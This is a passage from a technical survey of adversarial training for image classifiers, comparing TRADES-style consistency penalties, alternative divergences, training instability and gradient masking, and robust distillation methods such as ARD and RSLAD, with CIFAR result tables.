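| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% | 71.03% |
| Decoupled form, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% | 71.03% |
| Stop-gradient on Δ′ removed | 62.69% | 30.42% | 71.60% |
| Smoothed class-average weights added | 65.76% | 31.91% | 71.91% |

The first two rows have identical gradients in theory, so the differences between them give a rough idea of the noise. Removing the stop-gradient raised robust accuracy by 0.22 points, barely more than those differences. The change mattered more in distillation, where it accounted for most of the gain. This is consistent with the gradients, because in TRADES the squared error is already active on the clean side.

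The class-average weights produced nearly all of the improvement in robustness. Their effect on clean accuracy is less clear, because the model with 31.91% robust accuracy has 65.76% clean accuracy in the main comparison but 63.40% in the tables that test it under other attacks. The gain over KL is 2.9 points with the first figure and 0.5 with the second. The weights' effect also depends on the temperature that Cui and colleagues apply before averaging the predictions. At a temperature of 1, clean accuracy was 59.99%, almost six points below the main result, and robust accuracy was 31.35%.

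Unlike MART's lead over TRADES, the new loss's lead holds under a strong attack. The new loss gained 0.7 points under 20-step PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack, and stayed ahead at all six values of ε from 2/255 to 12/255.

The lead was smaller when training included synthetic images. Cui and colleagues took the training code of *Better Diffusion Models*, changed only the loss, and trained a WideResNet-28-10. With 20 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75% and clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. With 50 million for CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.37% and clean accuracy from 72.58% to 73.65%.

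### Other measures of disagreement

The decoupled loss keeps KL and adjusts its parts. Others have replaced it with a different measure of the distance between p and q. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions, when the local unit of length reflects how easily one could tell neighbouring distributions apart from samples:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

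The square roots of the probabilities in each prediction form a vector of length 1, and d is twice the angle between the two vectors. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) object in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* that the KL divergence only approximates this distance. The divergence is close to ½d² when p and q are nearly equal, but the two can behave very differently when an attack changes the prediction a lot.

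The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both predictions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and bounded, unlike KL. The table shows the values of these measures and the squared error Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² for two changes in the prediction. The small change is the three-class example. In the large one, the prediction goes from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

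| Measure | Small change | Large change | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖adversarial) | 0.229 | 4.45 | none |
| KL(adversarial‖clean) | 0.319 | 4.45 | none |
| ½d², Fisher–Rao | 0.268 | 3.71 | 4.93 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.064 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Squared error | 0.164 | 1.88 | 2 |

For the small change, half the squared Fisher–Rao distance lies between KL(clean‖adversarial) and KL(adversarial‖clean). Moving to the large change multiplies KL(clean‖adversarial) by 19, the Fisher–Rao penalty by 14, the squared error by 11 and Jensen–Shannon by 10. With KL, a larger share of the total penalty therefore comes from the images on which the attack succeeds most completely than with the other measures.

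Picot and colleagues replaced TRADES's penalty with λd² in both the inner attack and the weight update, and trained each network five times. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy was 85.98%, compared with 85.84% for TRADES, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.45%, compared with 50.47%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with TRADES and robust accuracy was 0.5 points higher. Training took 11 hours instead of nearly 14.

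The CIFAR-10 result depends on how TRADES is trained. In that comparison, Picot and colleagues trained both methods with the same settings, which differed from the original TRADES settings. Their second table includes another TRADES run with 84.79% clean and 52.12% robust accuracy, which is less accurate than the Fisher–Rao network on clean images but more robust. They also weighted the penalties differently, with β = 6 for KL and λ = 12 for d². KL is about ½d² when the two predictions are similar, so in that case the formulas as published make the Fisher–Rao penalty about four times as heavy. With 500,000 added photographs, the Fisher–Rao method gained less than 0.3 points over Carmon's robust self-training in both clean and robust accuracy.

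### Intermediate points and entropy

In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that raising the weight of the KL term above 9 stopped improving robustness, while clean accuracy kept falling. They suspected that the clean and adversarial predictions were too far apart for training to bring them together directly.

Their analysis uses Bregman divergences. Take any smooth, strictly convex function ψ, draw its tangent plane at q, and measure how far ψ(p) lies above that plane:

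B(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ∇ψ(q) · (p − q)

If ψ is the negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, this gap equals KL(p‖q). Training with TRADES then reduces the gap between the model's clean and adversarial predictions.

The picture leads to an inequality about stopping points. If m lies on the straight line between p and q, then

KL(p‖q) ≥ KL(p‖m) + KL(m‖q)

For the midpoint in the three-class example, the right side is 0.074 + 0.050 = 0.124, compared with 0.229 on the left. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with two, one from x to an intermediate image x\* and one from x\* to x′. They take x\* from an earlier step of the same PGD attack, so they need no second search. With two classes, the prediction on any image of intermediate difficulty lies on the line between p and q, but with more classes it may not, and then the inequality is not guaranteed.

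They also proved that in the two-class case, under conditions that include identical predicted classes, the network with higher entropy has the smaller KL term. Their second method adds a reward for entropy. Both methods were more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and worked best with a heavier penalty than TRADES could use.

A smaller KL term does not by itself show robustness. Suppose an attack reduces the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.40. Halving all the logits changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.45 and reduces the divergence from 0.55 to 0.19, but the attack still succeeds. Splitting also shrinks the loss, because KL is roughly quadratic for small changes, so two half-steps add up to about half the penalty of one full step. Part of the extra weight that can be used with these methods may simply offset the reduction caused by splitting or higher entropy,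 and only the AutoAttack results show a real gain.

### Replacing the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the problem further back, to what adversarial training asks of a network. Let t(x) be the true class probabilities for an image. For a blurred picture, these might be 0.9 for a cat and 0.1 for a dog. In terms of KL, Mądry's objective is

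M = average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of KL( t(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

This compares the prediction on the altered image with the truth about the original. If the change makes the animal slightly less cat-like, so that t(x′) is (0.8, 0.2), a network that predicts the right probabilities has a loss of 0.037. Only a network that predicts 0.9 throughout the region has zero loss. Pang considers it reasonable to keep the predicted class fixed within the region, but calls keeping every probability fixed "an overcorrection towards smoothness".

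Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network with the truth at the same point:

S = average of [ maximum over permitted x′ of KL( t(x′) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

The true probabilities now have zero error, so the ideal accurate model and the ideal robust model are the same. Pang and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a one-dimensional problem with known probabilities and 60,000 training points. A small network trained on S came close to the true curve, while one trained on M learned a flatter curve.

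For photographs nobody knows t(x′), and an attack on S would also need its gradient. When Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the necessary gradients with generative methods, the estimates were too noisy to use. They turned to a bound instead. Let D be a true distance, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Then, for every permitted x′,

D( t(x′), p(x′) ) ≤ D( t(x′), t(x) ) + D( t(x), p(x′) )

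Taking the maximum over x′ and averaging over images gives S ≤ M + C, where S and M now use D, and C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the permitted region. Rearranging the same inequality gives S ≥ |M − C|. Training can therefore lower S by lowering M, but once M is below C, lowering it further raises this lower bound. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. In their one-dimensional example, S started to rise at about the point where M fell below C.

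KL violates the triangle inequality, which is the reason given for replacing it. However, training with plain distances worked poorly. In a test of Mądry's method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each loss was run at three learning rates. For each loss, the table gives the run with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Loss | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 77.98% | 52.74% |
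| Sum of absolute differences | 70.02% | 47.76% |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 68.50% | 46.49% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 81.27% | 51.85% |
| KL | 82.74% | 53.02% |
| Squared error | 80.59% | 54.63% |

Squaring a distance makes the gradient grow with the disagreement between predictions, and a second theorem extends the bound to squared distances. Pang and colleagues chose the squared error. In TRADES with β = 6, it raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.44%, averaged over five runs. Only the clean gain is larger than the variation between runs, and it is well beyond it. In Mądry's method, the squared error raised robust accuracy by a point and left clean accuracy about the same.

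They then added the million diffusion images from *Fixing Data Augmentation*. That paper's WideResNet-28-10 had 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. Squared error with β = 6 gave 86.64% and 60.78%, and with β = 3 it gave 88.60% and 60.89%, after half as many epochs. Most of the extra clean accuracy came with the lower weight, which barely changed robust accuracy in that setting. On CIFAR-100, β = 4 raised clean accuracy from 59.18% to 62.08% and robust accuracy from 30.81% to 31.40%.

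These are useful improvements, but they lend the theory only indirect support. The networks did not train on S. They trained on M with a different measure, so the loss still asked for constant probabilities throughout the region, the very requirement that Pang and colleagues criticise. Nor does the bound single out the squared error. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the sum of absolute differences between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence, yields a similar bound for KL:

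| S − C | ≤ √(2M)

Here S and C use the sum of absolute differences, and M uses KL. The squared error may work better for a more ordinary reason, such as being bounded.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

Pang and colleagues also conclude from their definition that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, assuming the most probable class never changes within the permitted region. Under this assumption, a classifier that always picks the most probable class has the lowest possible natural error, and its boundary error is zero because no attack can change its answer. On this view, a trade-off can come only from limited data, an unsuitable loss or a network that cannot represent the ideal classifier.

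The examples given for the opposing view mostly violate that assumption. In the striped interval that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES, the attacker could move any input into a strip of the opposite class. Picot and colleagues give a less artificial example, with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in two dimensions and a straight boundary through the origin. The most accurate boundary correctly classifies 78.4% of clean inputs and 18.3% of attacked inputs, while the most robust one correctly classifies 60.8% and 30.9%.

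The conflict arises because the clouds are elongated. The most accurate boundary relies on a direction in which the classes differ only slightly but each has very little spread, and a small shift along that direction erases the difference. Picot's formulas imply that circular clouds would remove the conflict, because the boundary with the lowest clean error would also have the lowest error under attack.

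The attacker in this example is also very strong. The centres of the clouds are 0.096 apart and ε is 0.1, so the attacker can move an input from the centre of one class past the centre of the other. A classifier that ignored its input would have 50% accuracy with or without the attack, compared with 30.9% for the most robust boundary.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) analyses classifiers with mathematical guarantees in terms of the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier has because the classes overlap. If robustness at x requires a correct answer for every example in the surrounding region, it is harder to achieve where the true class is uncertain. Overlap then limits robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, and changing the loss cannot remove that limit.

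The human check by Bartoldson's team suggests that permitted changes at 8/255 alter the most probable class for a minority of CIFAR-10 photographs, so Pang's assumption seems to hold for most of them.

Limited data can cause a trade-off even without any such change in the truth, as in Raghunathan's linear regression example. Pang and colleagues also concede that a trade-off remains in practice when training data are finite, but expect it to shrink as data increase. Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since the leading network, trained with the TRADES loss on far more images, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the original TRADES network.

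## When TRADES only appears robust

A training run's random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. Changing the seed usually changes robust accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that the effect can be far larger with TRADES. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different seeds. The table shows two of these runs (PGD-10 is a ten-step attack).

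| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24.41% | 20.27% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% | 18.3 points |

Anyone comparing the two networks with PGD alone would choose the unstable one, which scores 4.3 points higher but has about half the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The common practice of choosing a checkpoint by its PGD score on validation images carries the same risk.

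### Comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack

In the unstable run, Square Attack, which uses random search, found errors that PGD missed. This is a sign of gradient masking, as with the released TRADES model for MNIST, because PGD would have found at least as many errors as a random search if the gradients had been reliable.

A small lead for Square Attack would be weaker evidence, because it tries thousands of images while PGD-10 takes only ten steps. But the stable run lost only four points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack under the same attacks, so the difference in effort cannot explain a loss of 18 points. The test can also miss masking. Square Attack was weaker than PGD against MART's CIFAR-10 network, which still showed signs of masking.

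### The settings that make it likely

Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of β, batch size and learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, the fault appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. It was also more common with smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes, so CIFAR-100 was more vulnerable than CIFAR-10.

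Smaller batches and higher learning rates both make the weight updates noisier, which may push a run into the unstable state. More surprisingly, a heavier consistency penalty (higher β) made the fault less common. Ten runs leave some uncertainty, since all ten would still succeed about 5% of the time if the true failure rate at β = 6 were 26%.

### An attack and a penalty with the same target

Mądry's attack increases the loss on a fixed label, but the TRADES attack increases the divergence between two outputs of the same network, which the weight update then reduces. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to this setup. As with logit pairing, an update can lower the penalty by reshaping the loss surface so that the attack fails, without making the network's predictions consistent across all allowed perturbations.

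The attack also does not use the label, so it can improve a prediction. Suppose class 1 is correct and the network narrowly misclassifies x, predicting (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The table compares two possible adversarial inputs.

| Prediction on x′ | KL(clean‖adversarial) | Cross-entropy with the label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.343 | 0.223 |
| (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) | 0.051 | 1.204 |

Of the two inputs, an attack that maximises the KL divergence chooses the one the network classifies correctly, while an attack on the label loss chooses the other. In the unstable runs, accuracy on the adversarial images rose above accuracy on the clean ones, so the inner attack was no longer finding anything close to the worst case.

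Another piece of evidence is a score called the first-order stationary condition, which measures how completely an attack has finished its search:

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here g is the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the pixels at x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A pixel adds nothing to the score if the attack has already moved it to the limit in the direction that raises the loss, and adds 2ε|gᵢ| if it is at the opposite limit. A score near zero therefore means that, judging by the local slope, the attack cannot raise the loss further. A high score means that the attack stopped where the slope still pointed to a much higher loss.

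The score was high in the unstable runs, and Li and colleagues found supporting evidence in the gradient norms. Since c(x′) cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, a high score also rules out vanishing gradients, which cause the masking in defensive distillation. In the unstable runs, the gradients are large but change so much between steps that following them does not lead to the worst input.

These measurements show that the attack fails, and two further experiments help explain why. When Li and colleagues replaced the inner attack with one on the label loss but kept the KL penalty in the weight update, the fault disappeared. The fault remained when they kept the KL attack and added adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. The KL penalty alone is therefore not enough to cause the fault, and the choice of inner attack matters.

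However, using the label in the attack does not always prevent masking, as MART's results suggest. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) found noticeable masking when the inner attack maximised a margin loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop in training with single-step attacks. Pan penalised the squared difference between the logits for the adversarial image and those for a reference image. When the reference was the attack's random starting point, training flattened the gradient direction that the attack used, and robustness collapsed. Using the clean image as the reference avoided this loop. TRADES also uses the clean image as its reference,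 but its attack starts almost exactly there. It may therefore be prone to the same loop, although its attack takes ten steps and Pan tested only single-step attacks.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that TRADES had more stable gradients than Mądry's method when the training labels were random.

### Recovery and added noise

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, and their PGD and AutoAttack results agreed again. This suggested that a small disturbance might push a network out of the unstable state. Li and colleagues therefore monitored the stationarity score during training and added Gaussian noise to the input images whenever the score passed a threshold. In their experiments, this corrected the overestimation of robustness.

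The noise has the advantage of leaving the TRADES loss and its attack unchanged. Other suggested remedies are safer settings and retraining when the fault appears. Neither helps unless someone notices the problem, so a run at low β needs at least an occasional check with a stronger attack than the PGD used to select checkpoints.

### Which TRADES results are affected

Most published TRADES results use β = 5 or 6, where the fault seems to be rare. The original CIFAR-10 model, trained with β = 6, scores only 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, which is a normal gap for a robust network. The TRADES models at the top of RobustBench have AutoAttack scores, so masking against PGD would not inflate their ranking. The results most open to doubt are those at low β tested only with PGD. These include most of the β comparison in the TRADES paper, though that comparison used CIFAR-10,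 where the fault is less common than on CIFAR-100.

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-run experiment, but later results at β = 6 are consistent with it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compared TRADES with Mądry's method on several datasets and networks, using ten-step attacks to train both.

| Dataset and network | TRADES, PGD-10 | TRADES, AutoAttack | Mądry, PGD-10 | Mądry, AutoAttack |
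|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.66% | 46.42% | 50.99% | 46.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 52.14% | 47.77% | 51.89% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.16% | 22.79% | 27.61% | 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 30.15% | 24.85% | 29.57% | 25.20% |

TRADES loses between 4.2 and 5.4 points under AutoAttack, and Mądry's method loses between 4.4 and 4.7. The standard deviation of TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy is at most 0.24 points in these four settings. A single run as bad as Li's unstable one would have raised it to several points. CIFAR-100 with β = 6 is also a current setting, which Jung and Szyller (2026) use with batches of 128 in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES-based model in *MemLoss* (2025) lost only a little more accuracy when the attack used more steps or restarts.

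TRADES failed differently on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue. With two of the four networks that Teymourian and colleagues tried, a ResNet-18 and an SENet-18, accuracy was 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, the same as always predicting the most common class. A constant prediction makes the KL penalty zero, and training never moved away from it. With a WideResNet-28, clean accuracy had a mean of 56.96% and a standard deviation of 27.11 points, which fits two runs near 76% and one at 18.64%. Mądry's method reached 47% to 51% under AutoAttack on all four networks. Unlike masking, this failure is obvious from clean accuracy. It shows that β = 6 is not a safe setting for every dataset.

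### Cheaper inner attacks

The ten-step attack takes up most of the training time in TRADES. Single-step training is much faster but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, often within one epoch, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training. In one of Pan's runs with the fast gradient sign method, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack did not reveal the collapse.

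Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) shortened the attack in TRADES in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*. Their version, Fast TRADES, starts from a random point in the permitted region and takes one or two steps to maximise the KL divergence.

They also proposed a better starting point for the attack, called backward smoothing. Random pixel noise barely changes a network's output, so the attack begins from nearly the same output at every random start. Backward smoothing draws a random change to the logits, takes one gradient step to find a pixel change that roughly produces it, and starts the single attack step from there. This takes as much compute as a two-step attack. In the table, the PGD columns are for a ResNet-18 under a 100-step attack, the AutoAttack column is for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and the times are for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

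| Training | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps | 52.74% | 29.41% | 53.08% | 482 |
| Fast TRADES, one step | 46.98% | 21.33% | 43.84% | 126 |
| Fast TRADES, two steps | 48.78% | 25.47% | 48.20% | 164 |
| Backward smoothing | 52.50% | 30.50% | 51.13% | 164 |

Simply cutting the number of steps hurts TRADES, especially on CIFAR-100. Going from ten steps to one, TRADES lost 8.1 points on that dataset, while standard adversarial training lost 3.9. Backward smoothing recovers nearly all of the loss on the ResNet-18 in about a third of the time. On the larger network it is two points behind TRADES under AutoAttack, a gap that Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the network's size. Backward smoothing's lead on CIFAR-100 is less certain because it was measured only with PGD, which Li's team found least trustworthy on that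 dataset.

The TRADES loss also helps single-step training against sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that combining it with soft labels and a noisier starting point greatly narrowed the gap with multi-step training.

Teymourian and colleagues used TRADES, with its ten-step attack, as a benchmark for single-step methods. Their method, SORA, has no consistency penalty and adjusts the size of its single step to the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 79.68% clean accuracy and 43.97% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.19% and 46.42% for TRADES. SORA needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, while TRADES needs twelve forward and eleven backward.

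Other single-step methods keep a consistency penalty but replace the KL divergence. NuAT penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of differences between clean and adversarial logits across a batch. Its results depend heavily on the rest of the training procedure. In Teymourian's tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, NuAT averaged 35.53% accuracy under PGD-10 and 18.60% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 19 points under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 55.33% and 50.10% for the same method, dataset and type of network, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points under AutoAttack. They averaged the weights over training, smoothed the labels and chose the checkpoint with a validation set.

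Weight averaging may explain much of this difference. Pan combined the nuclear-norm penalty with a squared difference between clean and adversarial logits, and half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan reset the network to that average whenever its PGD-10 accuracy on validation images dropped too far. With the resets, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% that Pan and Yao measured for multi-step training with weight averaging.

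## Distillation from a robust teacher with ARD and RSLAD, 2019 to 2021

TRADES uses a network's own prediction on the clean image x as the soft label for the adversarial image x′. Adversarial distillation takes that soft label from a separate robust teacher instead. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes TRADES as self-distillation, with one network as both teacher and student. MART fits the same description because it compares the same two predictions and only weights the comparison differently.

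If p is a frozen teacher's prediction on x and q is the student's prediction on x′, KL(p‖q) still has gradient q − p with respect to the student's adversarial logits, but training can lower the penalty only by changing q. TRADES can also lower its penalty by making clean predictions less confident or, as happened on PathMNIST, by giving every image the same prediction. Neither works against a frozen teacher whose predictions differ from image to image. However, training never corrects the teacher's mistakes.

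### Distillation on clean images only

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* whether a student could learn robustness from a teacher's predictions on clean images alone, without the inner attack that makes adversarial training slow. Most of their students used MobileNetV2, a network of about 2.3 million weights designed for phones. On a single graphics processor, distilling this network on clean images took five hours, while adversarial training took 41.

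The students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's soft labels at temperature T = 30 and used no true labels. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, Mądry's method | ResNet-18 | 44.46% | 76.13% | 40.13% |
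| ResNet-18, Mądry's method | MobileNetV2 | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry's method | MobileNetV2 | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 56.61% | 85.60% | 21.69% |

Students distilled from the robust ResNet-18 kept 86% to 90% of its robust accuracy without training on any adversarial images. The WideResNet teachers were more robust, but their students kept much less of that robustness. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, write that distillation on clean images does not seem to transfer robustness, which is roughly true of the WideResNets but not of the ResNet-18.

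The student distilled from Mądry's WideResNet had 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points more than its teacher and close to that of a student distilled from an ordinary network. This is probably because a large network almost memorises its training images and becomes very confident about them, so its soft labels add little information to the true labels. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, similarly found that a ResNet-18 adversarially trained for more than about 100 epochs was still robust but no longer transferred its robustness to students. They attributed this to overfitting, which widens the gap between the top logit and the next one on training images.

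Even a small weight on the true label lowers the student's robust accuracy. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the label 1% of the loss, the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the ResNet-18 fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, and at 5% it fell to 9.65%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 82.93% and then 91.58%. Random flips and crops improved robust accuracy, which was 32.05% without them, because they let the student match the teacher at more points.

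PGD alone cannot rule out gradient masking in these students. Seguin and colleagues used the first two attacks in AutoAttack, which include the one based on ratios of logit differences. Their ResNet-18 teacher had 41.5% accuracy and a student of the same architecture had 30.4%. Most of the robustness is therefore real, though the student kept only 73% of it. (They matched the logits by absolute difference instead of using KL.)

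They also altered the teacher's logits to find out which ones the student needs. When they kept the top logit for each training image and shuffled the other nine, the student's robust accuracy fell to 13.3%. It fell to 0.1% when they also moved the top logit to the correct class for the roughly 20% of training images that the teacher had misclassified. Keeping the top three logits preserved almost 80% of the normal student's robustness, and keeping seven preserved about 99%. A student trained on clean images thus depends on the teacher's scores for the wrong classes, including the top scores on images the teacher misclassified.

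### The ARD loss

Goldblum and colleagues then put the attack back. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), minimises

loss = α T² · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) ) + (1 − α) · CE( student(x), y )

CE is the cross-entropy, and both networks divide their logits by T. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the teacher's soft labels for the clean images.
2. Attack the student with ten PGD steps that maximise the cross-entropy between its prediction and the true label y.
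3. Update the student's weights to bring its prediction on x′ closer to the teacher's soft label for x.

The attack uses only the student's gradients, and the teacher never receives x′. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set α = 1, which removes the label loss, so the true label affects training only through the attack. They used α = 0.93 on CIFAR-100.

The paper puts the student's prediction first inside the KL term. This is probably PyTorch's argument order, as in the TRADES code, with the teacher's prediction as the target. The notes to Zi and colleagues' code indicate that ARD implementations use PyTorch's KL function. By default, that function divides by the number of classes, which makes the KL term ten times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so Zi and colleagues multiply the term by ten for CIFAR-100.

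Some later papers print a different loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts the student on both sides of the KL term, which removes the teacher and gives the TRADES penalty. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) give a general formula that computes the teacher's target from x′, though their algorithm computes it from x. When Goldblum and colleagues tried computing the target from x′, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

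Their temperature for CIFAR-10 was again 30, which makes the soft labels almost uniform. A teacher's prediction of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) at T = 1 becomes (0.347, 0.335, 0.318). The factor T² compensates for these small differences. When T is large compared with the logits, T² · KL approaches half the variance, across classes, of the difference between the teacher's and student's logits. ARD at T = 30 is therefore close to adversarial logit pairing with a teacher, except that adding a constant to all the student's logits does not change the loss. Robust accuracy varied little with temperature, staying between 48.8% and 50.4% for five temperatures from 1 to 50.

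### ARD compared with training from scratch

The next table gives Goldblum and colleagues' results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under the same 20-step attack. All the teachers are WideResNets.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, ordinary teacher | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| ARD, TRADES teacher, α = 1 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD, TRADES teacher, α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |

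ARD with α = 1 beats Mądry's method on both measures, and with α = 0.95 it beats TRADES on both. With ARD, the TRADES teacher produces a student with 50.42% robust accuracy, up from 21.69% when distillation used only clean images. An ordinary, non-robust teacher still produces a student with 42.51%, so most of the robustness comes from attacking the student during training, and using a robust teacher adds about eight points. On CIFAR-100, ARD reached 27.64% robust accuracy, compared with 22.80% for Mądry's method and 28.36% for the teacher.

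ARD takes as long as adversarial training (41 hours each). A faster version updates the image and the weights from the same backward pass. It finished in about five hours and reached 37.07%, well below full ARD but 14 points above a network trained from scratch with the same shortcut.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 student reached 51.21% robust accuracy, compared with 44.46% for its ResNet-18 teacher. But the teacher was weak. Zi and colleagues later used the teacher's method and architecture to reach 49.11% under a 20-step PGD attack at the best checkpoint, with about seven points more clean accuracy. The TRADES baseline in the table also looks poor, since it is less robust than Mądry's method, and TRADES is usually more robust. ARD's lead over a well-tuned TRADES is smaller than these figures suggest.

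### The RSLAD loss

ARD still uses the true label in its attack and, when α is below 1, in the label loss. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), the method of Zi and colleagues, replaces it in both places with the teacher's soft label:

loss = (1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x) ) + α · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x′) )

The attack maximises the second divergence over x′. The paper's main equation has x instead of x′ in that term, which would leave the attack nothing to change, but its table of losses has x′. The temperature is 1 throughout. Zi and colleagues found the highest robust accuracy when the adversarial term had five times the weight of the clean one (α = 5/6), though any ratio above one to one gave nearly the same result.

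Suppose the teacher predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for a clean image whose true class is 1. The table compares three predictions the student might make on altered versions of that image.

| Student's prediction on x′ | Cross-entropy with true label | KL from soft label, T = 1 | T² · KL, T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

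Mądry's method trains on one-hot labels and attacks with the cross-entropy, so of the three altered images it would choose the one in the first row, which the student misclassifies. The update raises the score of class 1 and lowers the other two, and the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches (1, 0, 0).

**ARD** uses the same attack, which produces the same image. The update then moves the prediction towards (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and stops there. At T = 1, the gradients on the three logits are (−0.25, 0.25, 0), compared with (−0.55, 0.50, 0.05) for one-hot training. Raising T changes the size of the loss but not the prediction that minimises it.

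RSLAD has the same target on x′ as ARD, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), but chooses x′ differently. Its attack would pick the third row, where the student is right but far more confident than the teacher, so the update would *lower* the score of the correct class. The misclassified image would have no effect on that update. RSLAD also has a clean term that trains the student to predict the same probabilities on x itself, whereas ARD at α = 1 has no loss on x.

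The numbers are extreme, but RSLAD's attack, like the one in TRADES, doesn't necessarily look for errors.

### RSLAD results and ablation

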